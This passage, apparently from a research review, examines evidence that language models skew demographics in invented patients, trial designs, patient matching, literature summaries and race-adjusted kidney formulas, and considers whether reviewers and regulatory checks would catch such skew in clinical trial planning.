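A serious objection to using any of these results as evidence about cohort profiles is that a model asked for a patient may describe a typical case each time, even if it would predict a more varied cohort. A lecturer who needs a case of sarcoidosis for an exam might reasonably describe a Black woman, because her race and sex are clues to the diagnosis. The lecturer might give the same answer to a thousand students who asked separately, without believing that every patient is a Black woman. Docking and colleagues themselves note that models may default to prototypical cases because of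 patterns in their training data. In the UK experiment, the 250 patients had only nine names between them, which looks much more like one stock answer repeated than like a sample.

Medical teaching material favours instructive cases over common ones. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) describes a set of artificial patient records built from exam-style questions and compares their diagnoses with those in Synthea, a simulator whose patients match a real population. The category for general circumstances and contacts with health services, such as check-ups, accounts for 56.8% of diagnoses in Synthea but only 9.3% in the exam-based records. The comparison covers diseases rather than demographics, but a model that learned what a "case" is from such material would have learned from an unrepresentative set.

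The objection works well for sarcoidosis, rheumatoid arthritis and multiple sclerosis, where the models exaggerate a real difference, but badly for high blood pressure. In China, men make up 42% of people with high blood pressure, according to the survey figures that Liu and colleagues used, yet they made up 79% of Ernie's patients. If "typical" means most common, the typical patient there is a woman. In the US, about half of patients are men, so neither sex is typical, and being male does little to suggest the diagnosis. If the model's "typical case" is still a man, that case is itself an example of the stereotype the objection was meant to explain away.

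Part of the exaggeration might come from a technical setting. Models choose each word at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature adjusts how much randomness there is. Below 1, it favours the likelier options:

adjusted odds = original odds to the power of (1 ÷ temperature)

Zack and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7. If GPT-4 had given the correct probability of 66% to a patient with rheumatoid arthritis being a woman, and a single word had settled the patient's sex, this temperature would have raised the odds from about 1.94 to 1 to 2.58 to 1, or 72% women. GPT-4 actually produced 97% women. The team also found no substantial effect from varying the temperature between 0 and 1, so most of the skew must already be in the model's probabilities for this kind of request.

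One way to test the objection is to tell the model that a typical case isn't wanted. Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, instructed GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 to assign patients' demographics according to the real distribution for each disease and to avoid stereotypes. Each model wrote 100 cases for each of ten diseases. All five still deviated significantly from the real distribution of race for every disease.

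The paper reports the size of the deviation only as a chi-square statistic, which adds up the squared gaps between actual and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. The average ranged from 152 for GPT-4.1 to 211 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If all 100 cases came from a group that makes up 40% of patients, the statistic would be 150. A few extra cases from a small group can also raise it sharply, so these averages do not necessarily mean the errors were that large, but the instruction clearly did not produce representative patients.

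Even so, the result does not fully answer the objection. Each request was separate, so a model had no access to the patients it had already written and could not correct the balance. To get 40% Black patients in total, it would have to generate a Black patient with a probability of 40% each time. A model could have learned the right percentage and still fail to generate patients at that rate, much as people are bad at making up random numbers. Requesting a whole cohort in a single answer would avoid this problem.

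Researchers can also ask models for figures directly. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who work for the drug company Sanofi, did this for the frequency of diseases in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Responses by Large Language Models*. In late 2023, they put 21 questions to three chatbots and repeated each question on another day. The questions covered high blood pressure, diabetes, the nerve disease ALS and cancer of the larynx in the US, and some asked about particular age groups or one sex. ChatGPT-4's answers were within 10% of the correct figure 76% of the time, and 82% of the time for the two common diseases, high blood pressure and diabetes.

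Errors of up to 10% would distort a cohort profile much less than the invented patients do. If a disease is equally common in women and men, and a model underestimates its prevalence by 10% in women and overestimates it by 10% in men, both answers would count as nearly correct. Together they would imply that 45% of patients are women instead of 50%. Of the patients with high blood pressure that GPT-4 invented, 12% were women.

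This contrast is the best evidence for the typical-case objection, because it suggests that GPT-4 had better information than its invented patients reflect. But the evidence is indirect, because Zhu and colleagues did not ask what share of patients are women or Black. About a quarter of ChatGPT-4's answers were also wrong or missing, and the researchers concluded that the chatbots were not accurate enough for research on drug safety. ChatGPT-4's accuracy rose to about 90% when they gave it reference documents containing the figures.

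Some developers of artificial patients no longer let the model choose the patients' attributes. *Patient-Zero* (2025) describes a system that first sets each patient's attributes by stratified sampling, which means drawing fixed proportions from each group, based on disease statistics in a knowledge base. This keeps the proportions separate from the writing of the patients' stories. A trial team could similarly take the expected share of each group from patient data instead of asking a model for it.

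To find out how much of the skew would carry over to a real cohort profile, researchers could repeatedly ask one model to invent a patient with a given disease, and also ask it for the percentage of patients in each group and the expected baseline table for a particular trial in that disease. If the percentages and the table were accurate, a skew in the invented patients would matter mainly to people who use models to write cases. None of the experiments here makes that comparison.

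### How far the results apply to newer models

The newest models in these experiments date from 2025. Skew has evidently not fallen consistently as models have become more capable, so the results cannot be extrapolated to models from 2026. GPT-4o was less skewed than GPT-4 on heart disease, but o3-mini was more skewed towards Black patients than GPT-4, and larger open models tended to be more skewed than smaller ones.

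Published studies may also make the problem look more uniform than it is. In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 24 studies from 2021 to 2024 and found that 22 reported some bias. They caution that studies that find no bias are less likely to be published. Such publication bias is less of a concern for a 40-point gap across thousands of invented patients than for the small differences found in other kinds of test.

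*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* applied such a test to somewhat newer models in a related task. It compared the diagnostic accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash across patients of different races. When given medical images and a basic prompt, GPT-5 had 10% lower odds of a correct diagnosis for Black women than for White women. The image tests showed no significant racial differences with two more elaborate kinds of prompt. But the researchers either told the models who each patient was or built that information into the test, whereas a model producing a cohort profile must supply it itself.

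## Experiments on trial design, trial matching and trial summaries

Trial planners rarely need to invent patients, but they do need to draft protocols, find eligible patients, review earlier studies and identify who has kidney disease. Researchers have tested models on all four of these tasks, and the results support the warning from Neehal and colleagues less consistently than the experiments with invented patients do.

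### Designs that experts rated as more diverse

The best evidence against the worry comes from *Large Language Models in Randomized Controlled Trials Design* (Jin, Ong and colleagues, 2025), which gave OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo-Preview the titles, summaries, conditions and treatments of 20 late-stage randomised trials. For each trial, the model wrote the eligibility criteria, the sex and age of the people to recruit, the treatment arms and the outcome measures. Two clinicians compared its answers with the real designs and judged 72% correct overall, with 93% for treatment arms, 88% for recruitment, 55% for eligibility and 53% for outcomes.

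The clinicians also scored the model's designs and the real ones from 1 to 3 on six qualities, including inclusivity and diversity. The model's designs averaged more than 2 on every quality, and Jin and colleagues report that they were more diverse and more practical than the real ones. This suggests that models don't always make trials narrower.

However, the 88% for recruitment covers only which sexes and ages a trial admits, not the expected share of women or anything about race. Many trials admit men and women aged 18 or over, so a model could often be right by giving that answer every time.

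The 55% for eligibility is the share of the model's criteria that matched a real one, so real criteria the model left out don't lower it. It also doesn't show whether the unmatched criteria would have made the trial stricter or looser, which matters for the groups that strict criteria tend to exclude.

The diversity ratings are weak evidence too. Half of the trials already had published results, and the other half were newly registered. If both clinicians rated every design, each average within a half is based on 20 ratings, so changing one rating by one point would move the average by 0.05. The clinicians rated the designs blind only for the newly registered trials. They also rated only the written designs, and a trial may not recruit as diverse a group of participants as its design describes.

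Jin and colleagues chose trials published or registered after January 2024 so that they would not be in the model's training data. This works better for the newly registered trials, because a trial with published results has usually been in a public registry for years. But the model was about equally accurate on the published and the newly registered trials, so memorization probably doesn't explain much of its score.

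The experiment is relevant to the second step of the chain, where the model's output becomes skewed. It is mild evidence that a model's draft isn't necessarily narrower than a human team's. But the prompt didn't ask for baseline characteristics, and nobody ran a trial from the drafts.

### Matching patients to trials

Matching programs can also reduce enrolment after a trial has been planned. They compare patients' records with the eligibility criteria of open trials, and if they work worse for some groups, fewer people from those groups may enrol. This would affect the fourth step, where the trial itself changes, even if no model had predicted baseline characteristics. *Cohort Discovery* (Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) surveyed research on matching with language models and found that measurement of bias ranged from limited to non-existent.

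*Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2024) did measure it, using three public test collections with 183 patient notes in total. For each note, a model ranked trials by how well they suited the patient. The team produced versions of the notes that differed in a social detail, such as race, sex, income, homelessness or disability, but didn't change details that a trial's criteria explicitly depended on. They scored the rankings with NDCG@10, which rates the first ten trials and gives more credit for suitable trials near the top. A perfect ranking scores 100%.

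Race made little difference to GPT-4, which scored 71.0% for White and Native American patients and 73.2% for Black patients. A small version of Llama 3 varied more, from 67.7% for Native American patients to 72.6% for Asian patients. But it scored about 69% when the notes said "South Asian" or "East Asian". It is hard to think of a stereotype that would favour Asian patients but neither of those groups, so much of the five-point range may come from chance or wording. Ji and colleagues also describe significant declines for Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Native American, Middle Eastern and Pacific Islander patients.

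Other social details had larger effects. The table also shows scores after the team retrained two of the models with its correction method, EquityGuard.

| Detail in the note | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Llama 3, corrected | Mistral | Mistral, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.5% | 71.1% |
| LGBT+ | 85.7% | 57.4% | 65.6% | 66.9% | 63.3% |
| Low income | 75.0% | 81.3% | 89.8% | 73.4% | 56.7% |
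| Unemployed | 70.3% | 83.4% | 87.4% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Disabled | 75.8% | 79.1% | 59.9% | 50.4% | 56.9% |
| Illiterate | 78.5% | 58.5% | 64.0% | 57.9% | 61.0% |
| Homeless | 80.4% | 66.8% | 71.3% | 65.4% | 68.8% |

The effects don't consistently disadvantage poor or marginalised patients. GPT-4 ranked trials nine points better for homeless patients than for patients whose notes included no social detail. It is unclear why an irrelevant fact would help, though possibly it is because the rows don't all use the same notes. Even so, a matching program whose accuracy varies this much with a patient's housing or disability would be risky to use for recruitment.

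### What the correction did

EquityGuard trains a model on sets of three notes about the same medical case. In one example, the first note describes a 40-year-old patient with diabetes, the second adds that the patient is African-American, and the third adds a low income as well. The model represents each note as a list of numbers. Training moves the first two notes closer together and pushes the third away, using this penalty:

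penalty = max(0, 1 + distance from first note to second − distance from first note to third)

The penalty is zero when the third note is at least one unit further from the first note than the second note is. Training adds a tenth of this penalty to the ordinary penalty for ranking trials badly.

For race, the correction worked as intended. Llama 3's range shrank from about five points to less than one. The team also reports that two measures of unequal treatment fell by about 28% and 32% on average.

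Nine of the twelve scores for the other social details rose, but Llama 3's score for disabled patients fell by 19 points and Mistral's for low-income patients by 17. The gap between Llama 3's best and worst categories grew from 26 points to 30, while Mistral's shrank from 23 to 19.

The choice of the third note might be part of the reason. Moving the first two notes together should make the model less sensitive to race. But the third note describes the same medical case, so pushing it away makes the model more sensitive to a second social detail, which seems to work against the aim. FairPM, a different correction described in *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*, greatly reduced the gaps between groups while slightly reducing accuracy.

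Reading a matching program's explanations may not reveal a bias either. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) took cases in which a model had rejected a patient and rewrote the record so that the stated reason no longer applied. The best of the ordinary matching programs then accepted the patient only 65% of the time, and another only 49%. A clinician judged about 80% of a sample of the rewritten records valid, so faulty rewrites may explain some of the remaining rejections. The experiment didn't test race or sex, but it is relevant to the third step, where people decide whether to accept a model's output, because a coordinator who checks the stated reason may not be checking what caused the rejection.

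### Newer models and changed patient details

Tests of treatment decisions in newer models have found much less bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models from Meta, DeepSeek and Qwen. The models read descriptions of patients in pain, rated the pain and made decisions about opioids. Each description had eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, with the same medical details. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, and others suggested them only through a name.

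Young and Matthews compared each version with the one about a White man. With 1,386 comparisons in the main panel, about 70 would be significant at the usual 5% level even if race and sex had no effect. None of the differences remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. On 50 cases written by clinicians, almost all the differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero, within a margin of 0.25 points on a 0-to-10 scale.

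The results for opioids are less conclusive. An earlier part of the study, with four open models and six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. It could therefore have missed a gap as large as the one in a study of emergency departments that Young and Matthews cite, where 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. The choice of model and settings made a much larger difference than race or sex. The White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and settings.

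Two studies of medical images and reports also found only small effects. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, the text-only tests found four significant racial differences in 108 comparisons, about as many as would be expected by chance. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, which analysed 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended very slightly more invasive treatment for Black, Asian and Middle Eastern patients than for White patients.

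A fair model can pass these tests by ignoring the patient's race and sex, but it can't produce a cohort profile that way. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, came closer to that task by asking seven chatbots, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3, to compare groups. Each question described two ten-year-olds who differed in only one respect, such as household income, and asked which had the higher risk of obesity.

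The chatbots chose the low-income child in 40 of 42 decisions. Most of them also rated Black and Hispanic children at higher risk than White children in most of the six areas tested, which included diet and sleep. The direction of these ratings matches the US population, where obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children, but the chatbots were told that everything else was equal and could have answered "equal risk".

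This is relevant to the second step, but Wang and colleagues didn't ask for percentages, so their results can't show whether the newer models would exaggerate a group's share of patients.

### Ages lost or invented in summaries

A team designing a trial first reads about earlier studies, which a model can summarise. If the summary misstates who took part, the designers start from a skewed source. This is the first step of the chain, except that the model introduces the skew and the original studies may be sound.

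Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Do Not See Age* with 44 systematic reviews, which combine the available studies on a question. Fifteen reviews covered children, 14 covered adults under 60 and 15 covered older adults. GPT-4.1 Nano, Qwen 2.5 and Longformer each summarised the abstracts of the studies behind each review. The team compared the age details in each summary with those in the published review, measuring retention (the share of the review's age details that appear in the summary) and invention (the share of the summary's age details with no match in the review). Their overall score subtracts invention from retention and also penalises summaries that are too long.

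According to the paper's introduction, summaries about adults under 60 kept the smallest share of age details and had the most invented ones. Summaries about children and older adults were more accurate. But the abstract describes summaries about under-represented populations as more prone to invented details, which is hard to reconcile with that result. GPT-4.1 Nano and Longformer preserved age details better than Qwen.

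The measure of invention probably makes the models look worse than they were. If an original study reported an age range that the review left out, a summary that included it would lose marks for a correct detail. The overall score also correlated at 0.97 with BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a text's wording matches a reference. Low scores may therefore partly reflect generally poor summaries rather than a specific problem with age.

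Even a few such errors could mislead a trial team. For example, if earlier trials of a diabetes drug enrolled only people under 60 but the summary just says "adults", the team might assume that the usual dose is safe for 75-year-olds. If the summary wrongly says the trials included older adults, the team might see no need to recruit more of them.

### Race-adjusted formulas

A social bias can also affect a measurement that looks purely medical. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. They commonly suspect chronic kidney disease when this estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) is below 60. A widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, so Black patients with unadjusted estimates between about 52 and 60 appeared to be above the threshold. For example, an estimate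 of 54 became about 63.

Mensah (2026), in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*, explains that the adjustment artificially raised estimates for people of African descent. A consensus statement in 2021 recommended equations without race. The choice of equation can determine who is admitted to a trial. Under the old adjustment, a trial that admits only people with an eGFR below 60 would reject the patient in the example, while a trial that excludes such people for safety would admit the patient. *Enhancing end-stage renal disease outcome prediction* notes that switching to the new equation can change patients' disease stages and therefore the makeup of a study's cohort.

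A variable list wouldn't reveal the problem. As with "Race", CTBench would give a model full credit for "eGFR" whichever definition the team uses.

*Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the 2009 and 2021 equations in adults in Amsterdam. The two agreed on who had chronic kidney disease for about 99% of participants. But the average eGFR of participants of Ghanaian origin was 3 units above that of people of non-African descent with the 2009 equation and about 10 units below it with the 2021 equation. Kidney trials tend to recruit people near the threshold, so the choice of equation would change the classification of a larger share of their candidates.

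Earlier researchers had asked chatbots how to calculate eGFR and often received race-based equations. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured how large an adjustment models make in practice. They generated 20,000 imaginary patients with random combinations of age, sex, creatinine and race (Black or White), and asked three models to estimate each patient's eGFR. They then fitted an equation of the same form as the 2009 one to the answers:

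eGFR = constant × creatinine terms × age term × sex factor (if female) × race factor (if Black)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, so ordinary linear regression can estimate each factor. A race factor of 1 means no adjustment. The last column shows the result of multiplying the patient's unadjusted estimate of 54 by each factor.

| Source of the estimate | Race factor | Adjusted estimate |
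|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 62.6 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 62.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 54.4 |

GPT-4's factor is almost the same as the one in the 2009 equation, which suggests that the model had learned that equation or its results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a larger adjustment than the 2009 equation. Its factor is close to the 1.21 in the older MDRD equation, so the model may have learned from both equations. Gemini 1.5 Pro made almost no adjustment.

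Han and colleagues also found racial adjustments in the models' estimates of lung function. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that European and American medical societies endorsed race-neutral equations for lung function in 2023. It adds that some groups have urged caution, because race is a strong predictor in some formulas and removing it could widen disparities.

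These results support the first two steps of the chain, because the models reproduced a bias from older medical sources in their own estimates. The study appeared in 2026, but its models date from 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't show whether current models still make the adjustment. A trial team can avoid the risk by choosing an equation and having ordinary software calculate the result.

### Synthetic trial participants

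*KMGen* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that creates artificial patient records for completed cancer trials, whose real records are often confidential. A language model reads the trial's registry record and fills in a form with details such as the participants' average age, sex ratio, racial mix and side effects. A conventional program then generates individual patients at random from those figures. The demographics come from the trial's published results, so the model has less opportunity to substitute a stereotype.

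The team tested KMGen on three cancer trials, generating each set of patients 30 times and comparing them with real records that the model hadn't been given. For sex and general fitness, five of six comparisons had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.013 or less. This measure is 0 when two groups have the same makeup. If it was calculated with base-2 logarithms, a value of 0.013 could mean that a trial with 50% women became a synthetic group with 37%, although the actual differences may have been smaller.

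The reported comparison doesn't cover race. The form has a space for it, but the program builds its patient types from age, sex, fitness and other illnesses, so race doesn't affect their risks.

KMGen may therefore avoid some of the skew at the second step, but it keeps any skew from the first. Keeping that skew is appropriate for reanalysing the original trial, but a team that used the synthetic group to plan a new trial would reproduce the original's enrolment pattern.

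The synthetic records would also be unreliable for judging whether a treatment works differently in women. In KMGen, a patient's sex affects the risk of side effects but not survival. An analyst who compared the survival benefit in men and women would find no difference except by chance, even if there was a large one in the real trial.

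## Use in real trial planning and the checks a plan must pass

Drug companies, hospitals and data firms are building language models into trial planning, but most of the public evidence from 2026 consists of announcements and tests on old data. It shows more about what the tools can do than about which decisions they have influenced. The evidence that people accept skewed suggestions from a computer is stronger, but most of it concerns diagnosis.

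### Who uses models, and for which decisions

One use is finding eligible patients. Researchers at Stanford have built ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask questions about patients' records in ordinary language. *AI and The Changing Landscape of Clinical Trials* (2026), an article from the American College of Cardiology, describes efforts to find suitable trials for a given patient, or to search a clinician's whole patient population for matches to a given trial. The protocol already exists at this stage, so a model's error affects who hears about the trial rather than how the team designs it.

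Other tools work on the protocol. *A multi-agent AI system integrating real-world data and competitive intelligence*, an abstract from the data company ConcertAI, describes three agents (language models with assigned tasks) that evaluate draft eligibility criteria using patient data, a searchable copy of ClinicalTrials.gov and information about competing trials. Comparing a draft with competing trials could spread a field's habits, because an age limit of 75 looks normal if every competitor has one. The abstract is the vendor's description of its own product and doesn't show that any sponsor has run a trial based on the recommendations.

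Announcements from larger organisations are vaguer. pharmaphorum's *AZ and Oracle team up on AI platform for clinical trials* (2026) reports that AstraZeneca has launched a project with Oracle to improve clinical research with AI and patient data. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *An End-to-End Agentic AI Platform to Automate Clinical Trials* (2026) advertises an October talk by a Duke team on a platform described in the title as a proof of concept. Neither shows that a model has set the criteria or recruitment targets of a real trial.

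*Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (Knapen, van Kruchten and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field with a focus on cancer and concludes that researchers have tested most applications only on past data or at a single centre. AutoTrial, for example, uses a language model to write eligibility criteria and did well in an evaluation on more than 70,000 trials. If the evaluation rewarded agreement with the original criteria, it has the same weakness as CTBench.

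For patient matching, the review cites a meta-analysis of ten studies with more than 50,000 patients, in which AI tools exceeded 80% accuracy compared with human screening. An average can hide a poor result for a small group. If a tool is right for 60% of a group that makes up a tenth of patients and for 85% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still 82.5%. Knapen and colleagues call for further validation across sexes, ages and ethnicities, and note that the effect on actual recruitment is understudied.

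Saram Consulting's *Five Agents, One Protocol, Zero Prospective Validation* (2026) is similarly sceptical, although the firm sells AI software to the life-science industry. The paper concludes that the deployed systems are real, but that most of the percentages quoted for them are companies' own figures, given without a method and sometimes without a source. It also finds very little independent research on software that ranks trial sites, and the choice of sites strongly affects who enrols.

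A new standard format may speed up the use of models in drafting trial protocols. According to Saram Consulting, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug regulators, adopted an electronic protocol template in November 2025. The template divides a protocol into labelled fields, which software can query and revise much more easily than a 140-page document. Teams could also use the format to record which fields a model filled in.

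### EmulatRx

EmulatRx, from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, has the most detailed public description of these systems. Its developers published it in *Nature Communications* in July 2026. As Weill Cornell Medicine's *AI Research Team Could Streamline Clinical Trial Design* explains, it divides the work among five agents:

- The Supervisor manages the work and combines the results.
- The Trialist reviews past studies and extracts their eligibility criteria, treatments and outcomes.
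- The Informatician turns those criteria into database queries that find matching patients in health records.
- The Clinician checks that the design makes medical sense.
- The Statistician estimates how the treatment might perform.

The agents use target trial emulation, which means describing the randomised trial one would like to run, then imitating it with records from ordinary care. For heart failure, septic shock and kidney injury, the developers used MIMIC-IV, a public database from one Boston hospital. For Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, they used records from five New York City health systems.

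This design avoids one source of skew because a team can count the women among real heart failure patients instead of relying on a model's prediction of the typical patient. Weill Cornell Medicine points out that the records include older adults and people with several illnesses, whom trials often leave out. But the patients of one Boston hospital are not the target population of a national trial, and the Trialist still starts from past trials and may carry over their restrictions.

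*TrialGenie* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes what appears to be an earlier version, with the same five agents and several of the same developers. In its three example studies, the Clinician agent chose variables from a master list based on the hospital's records. The final dataset for the septic shock study had 82 variables, including blood tests, vital signs and severity scores. The agent could choose only from the list, so if the hospital never recorded patients' education, the agent could not select it.

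TrialGenie can also replace or drop variables with many missing values. In one example, the agents discuss using base excess, a measure of blood acidity, as a substitute for lactate. That substitution makes medical sense, but income has no laboratory substitute, and hospitals often record social characteristics incompletely. A rule that drops incomplete variables unless they seem critical could therefore remove social characteristics first. Li and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

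The preprint's main text gives the size of each example cohort but not its makeup by sex or race. The variables in the heart failure study included age and gender. The kidney study compared the treatment's effect in men and women and in patients above and below 65. None of the three example studies compared racial groups.

The agents look for such differences mainly when the overall effect is not statistically significant. In the earlier example, where a treatment prevents more heart attacks in men than in women, a large trial would find a clear overall benefit, so this rule would not lead the agents to compare the sexes. The published system may do better, since Weill Cornell Medicine reports that it flagged treatments that helped one group but posed risks to another.

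TrialGenie can also measure how much each eligibility rule changes the estimated treatment effect, by estimating the effect under many combinations of rules and averaging the change each rule makes. A rule that excludes many women but barely changes the estimate is a good candidate for removal, which could widen the trial. But a rule that excludes people in whom the drug works poorly will make the drug look better, so a sponsor might want to keep it.

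Across five trials, GPT-4o made 12 errors when translating criteria into database queries, and three smaller models made between 47 and 59 each. The most common error was linking a medical concept to the wrong database code, and about one error in seven was leaving a concept out. An omitted exclusion rule can go unnoticed because the query may still run and return the wrong patients, whereas a query with faulty syntax usually fails.

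The heart failure example is a warning about relying on agents to check one another. TrialGenie emulated a trial of the drug nesiritide and found a 27% lower hazard of adverse events, which Li and colleagues describe as consistent with existing evidence. The real trial, ASCEND-HF, randomised about 7,000 patients and found no significant reduction in deaths or heart failure readmissions within 30 days. The Clinician agent reviewed the emulated result and recommended better patient matching and some subgroup analyses, but Li and colleagues mention no objection to the main finding.

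Weill Cornell Medicine says EmulatRx needs broader validation before clinical or commercial use. Its developers are working on a commercial version and hope to offer it for university trials.

### Why a skewed trial would be hard to trace

None of these accounts describes a trial in which a model's prediction skewed who took part. According to Saram Consulting, no prospective trial has used a protocol produced by EmulatRx, so EmulatRx cannot yet have skewed enrolment in one. The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, because such a case would be hard to recognise.

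Clinical Leader's *AI Can Help Design Better Trials*, a 2026 column by a recruitment consultant, points out that a team fixes the eligibility criteria, visit schedule, countries and sites, all of which shape enrolment, before it approaches the first patient. When enrolment is lower than expected, sponsors tend to look at the advertising and at how many calls the sites are making. They are unlikely to suspect a faulty planning figure from two years earlier, particularly if the team has since copied it into several documents.

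A trial skewed by a language model would also look like many others, because cancer trials already enrol too few Black patients, mostly for reasons unrelated to language models. To show that a model caused the skew, one would need to know whom the team would have enrolled without it.

Comparing many trials could reveal an average effect. Suppose that models lower the share of women by 5 percentage points, and that the share varies between similar trials with a standard deviation of 10 points. Researchers would need about 63 trials planned with a model and 63 planned without one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to know which trials were in which group, but sponsors don't usually publish how they drafted their plans. Trials also take years, so many planned with a model in 2025 or 2026 won't have reported results yet.

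### Would a reviewer notice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough scrutiny. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, in which 457 US clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Predictions from deliberately biased models, one of which overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Image-based explanations of the predictions didn't significantly help.

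Physicians also make errors by following language models' advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 physicians advice from ChatGPT on six cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others, even though all the physicians had taken a course on using AI.

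The wording of a suggestion can affect decisions as much as its content. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health emergency. Without advice, their choices showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased language model recommended calling the police, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the model only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed unbiased. A planning tool that reports "past trials enrolled 35% women" may therefore do less harm than one that recommends enrolling 35%.

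Unlike the people in these experiments, trial designers work in teams, have weeks rather than minutes, and can look up the share of women among patients. The effect may therefore differ in size in real trial planning, and a careful statistician could catch a wrong percentage.

A missing variable is harder to catch because there is nothing on the page to question. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group, whose diagram left out three of the main categories, should have attributed about 47% to it but attributed only 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

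Computer aids seem to make such oversights more common. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students with an automated aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with about 3% for students without the aid. Neither experiment involved clinical trials, but both suggest that a reviewer would notice "35% women" more readily than they would notice that menopausal status is missing.

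Expert ratings of a model's output don't necessarily solve this. The questionnaire for TrialGenie's Clinician agent had 18 questions on topics such as readability, factual accuracy and creativity. It included a question on whether the answer was detailed enough, on which GPT-4o scored 4.88 out of 5, but no question on whether the answer had left out a relevant patient characteristic. EmulatRx learns from experts' corrections, so it may keep making an omission that no expert corrects.

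### Checks before enrolment

Several laws, policies and reporting standards could expose a skew that the designers miss. They are much better at catching a wrong cohort profile than an incomplete variable list.

| Check | Skew it could catch | Skew it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| NIH inclusion policy | A plan with too few women or too few people from a racial or ethnic minority | Unrecorded income or education |
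| FDA diversity action plan | Enrolment goals that don't match the patient population | Skew in characteristics without a goal |
| SPIRIT 2025 (protocols) | Narrow eligibility criteria, visible to a reader | A plausible but wrong cohort profile |
| FDA and EMA documents on AI | Poorly tested models that support regulatory decisions | Models that only help with early drafting |
| US results-reporting rule | Too few participants from a group, after the trial | Characteristics that staff never recorded |
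| CONSORT 2025 (trial reports) | An unrepresentative baseline table, after the trial | The model's part in causing it |

A 1993 law requires clinical research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to include women and members of minority groups. Applicants fill in a table showing how many people they plan to enrol by sex, race and ethnicity, which amounts to a cohort profile. A hurried team might ask a model to fill it in. Reviewers would probably question a heart trial with 10% women, but they might accept 35% if they compare it with past trials instead of with the share of women among patients.

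The policy also requires late-stage NIH trials to plan a valid analysis of differences between groups, but that analysis doesn't need high statistical power. The trial with 500 women described earlier could meet this requirement and still not show clearly whether the treatment helps them. Since 2019, NIH has also asked applicants to justify excluding people based on age.

The FDA may eventually have a broader check. A December 2022 law requires sponsors of late-stage drug trials and many device studies to submit diversity action plans, which set enrolment goals by age, sex, race and ethnicity and explain the reasons for them. The FDA's draft guidance of June 2024 advised basing the goals on how common the disease is in each group. A team following this advice would have to look up real patient figures, and would then see if a model's profile was far off.

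The FDA removed the draft from its website in January 2025 and restored it the following month under a court order. It then missed the June 2025 deadline for a final version. The legal duty covers only trials that start enrolling more than 180 days after the final guidance appears. Before then, sponsors can prepare such plans voluntarily.

Ethics committees must also approve most trials, and US federal rules require them to check that participants are selected equitably. This check should catch an unjustified ban on older patients, but it is less likely to catch a recruitment target that is ten percentage points too low, because such a target excludes nobody.

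SPIRIT 2025 is a checklist of 34 items that a trial protocol should cover. The items include the eligibility criteria and the plans for collecting baseline data, so an outside reader can examine both. The checklist is a reporting standard rather than a law. A protocol can satisfy it without comparing the expected participants with the target population.

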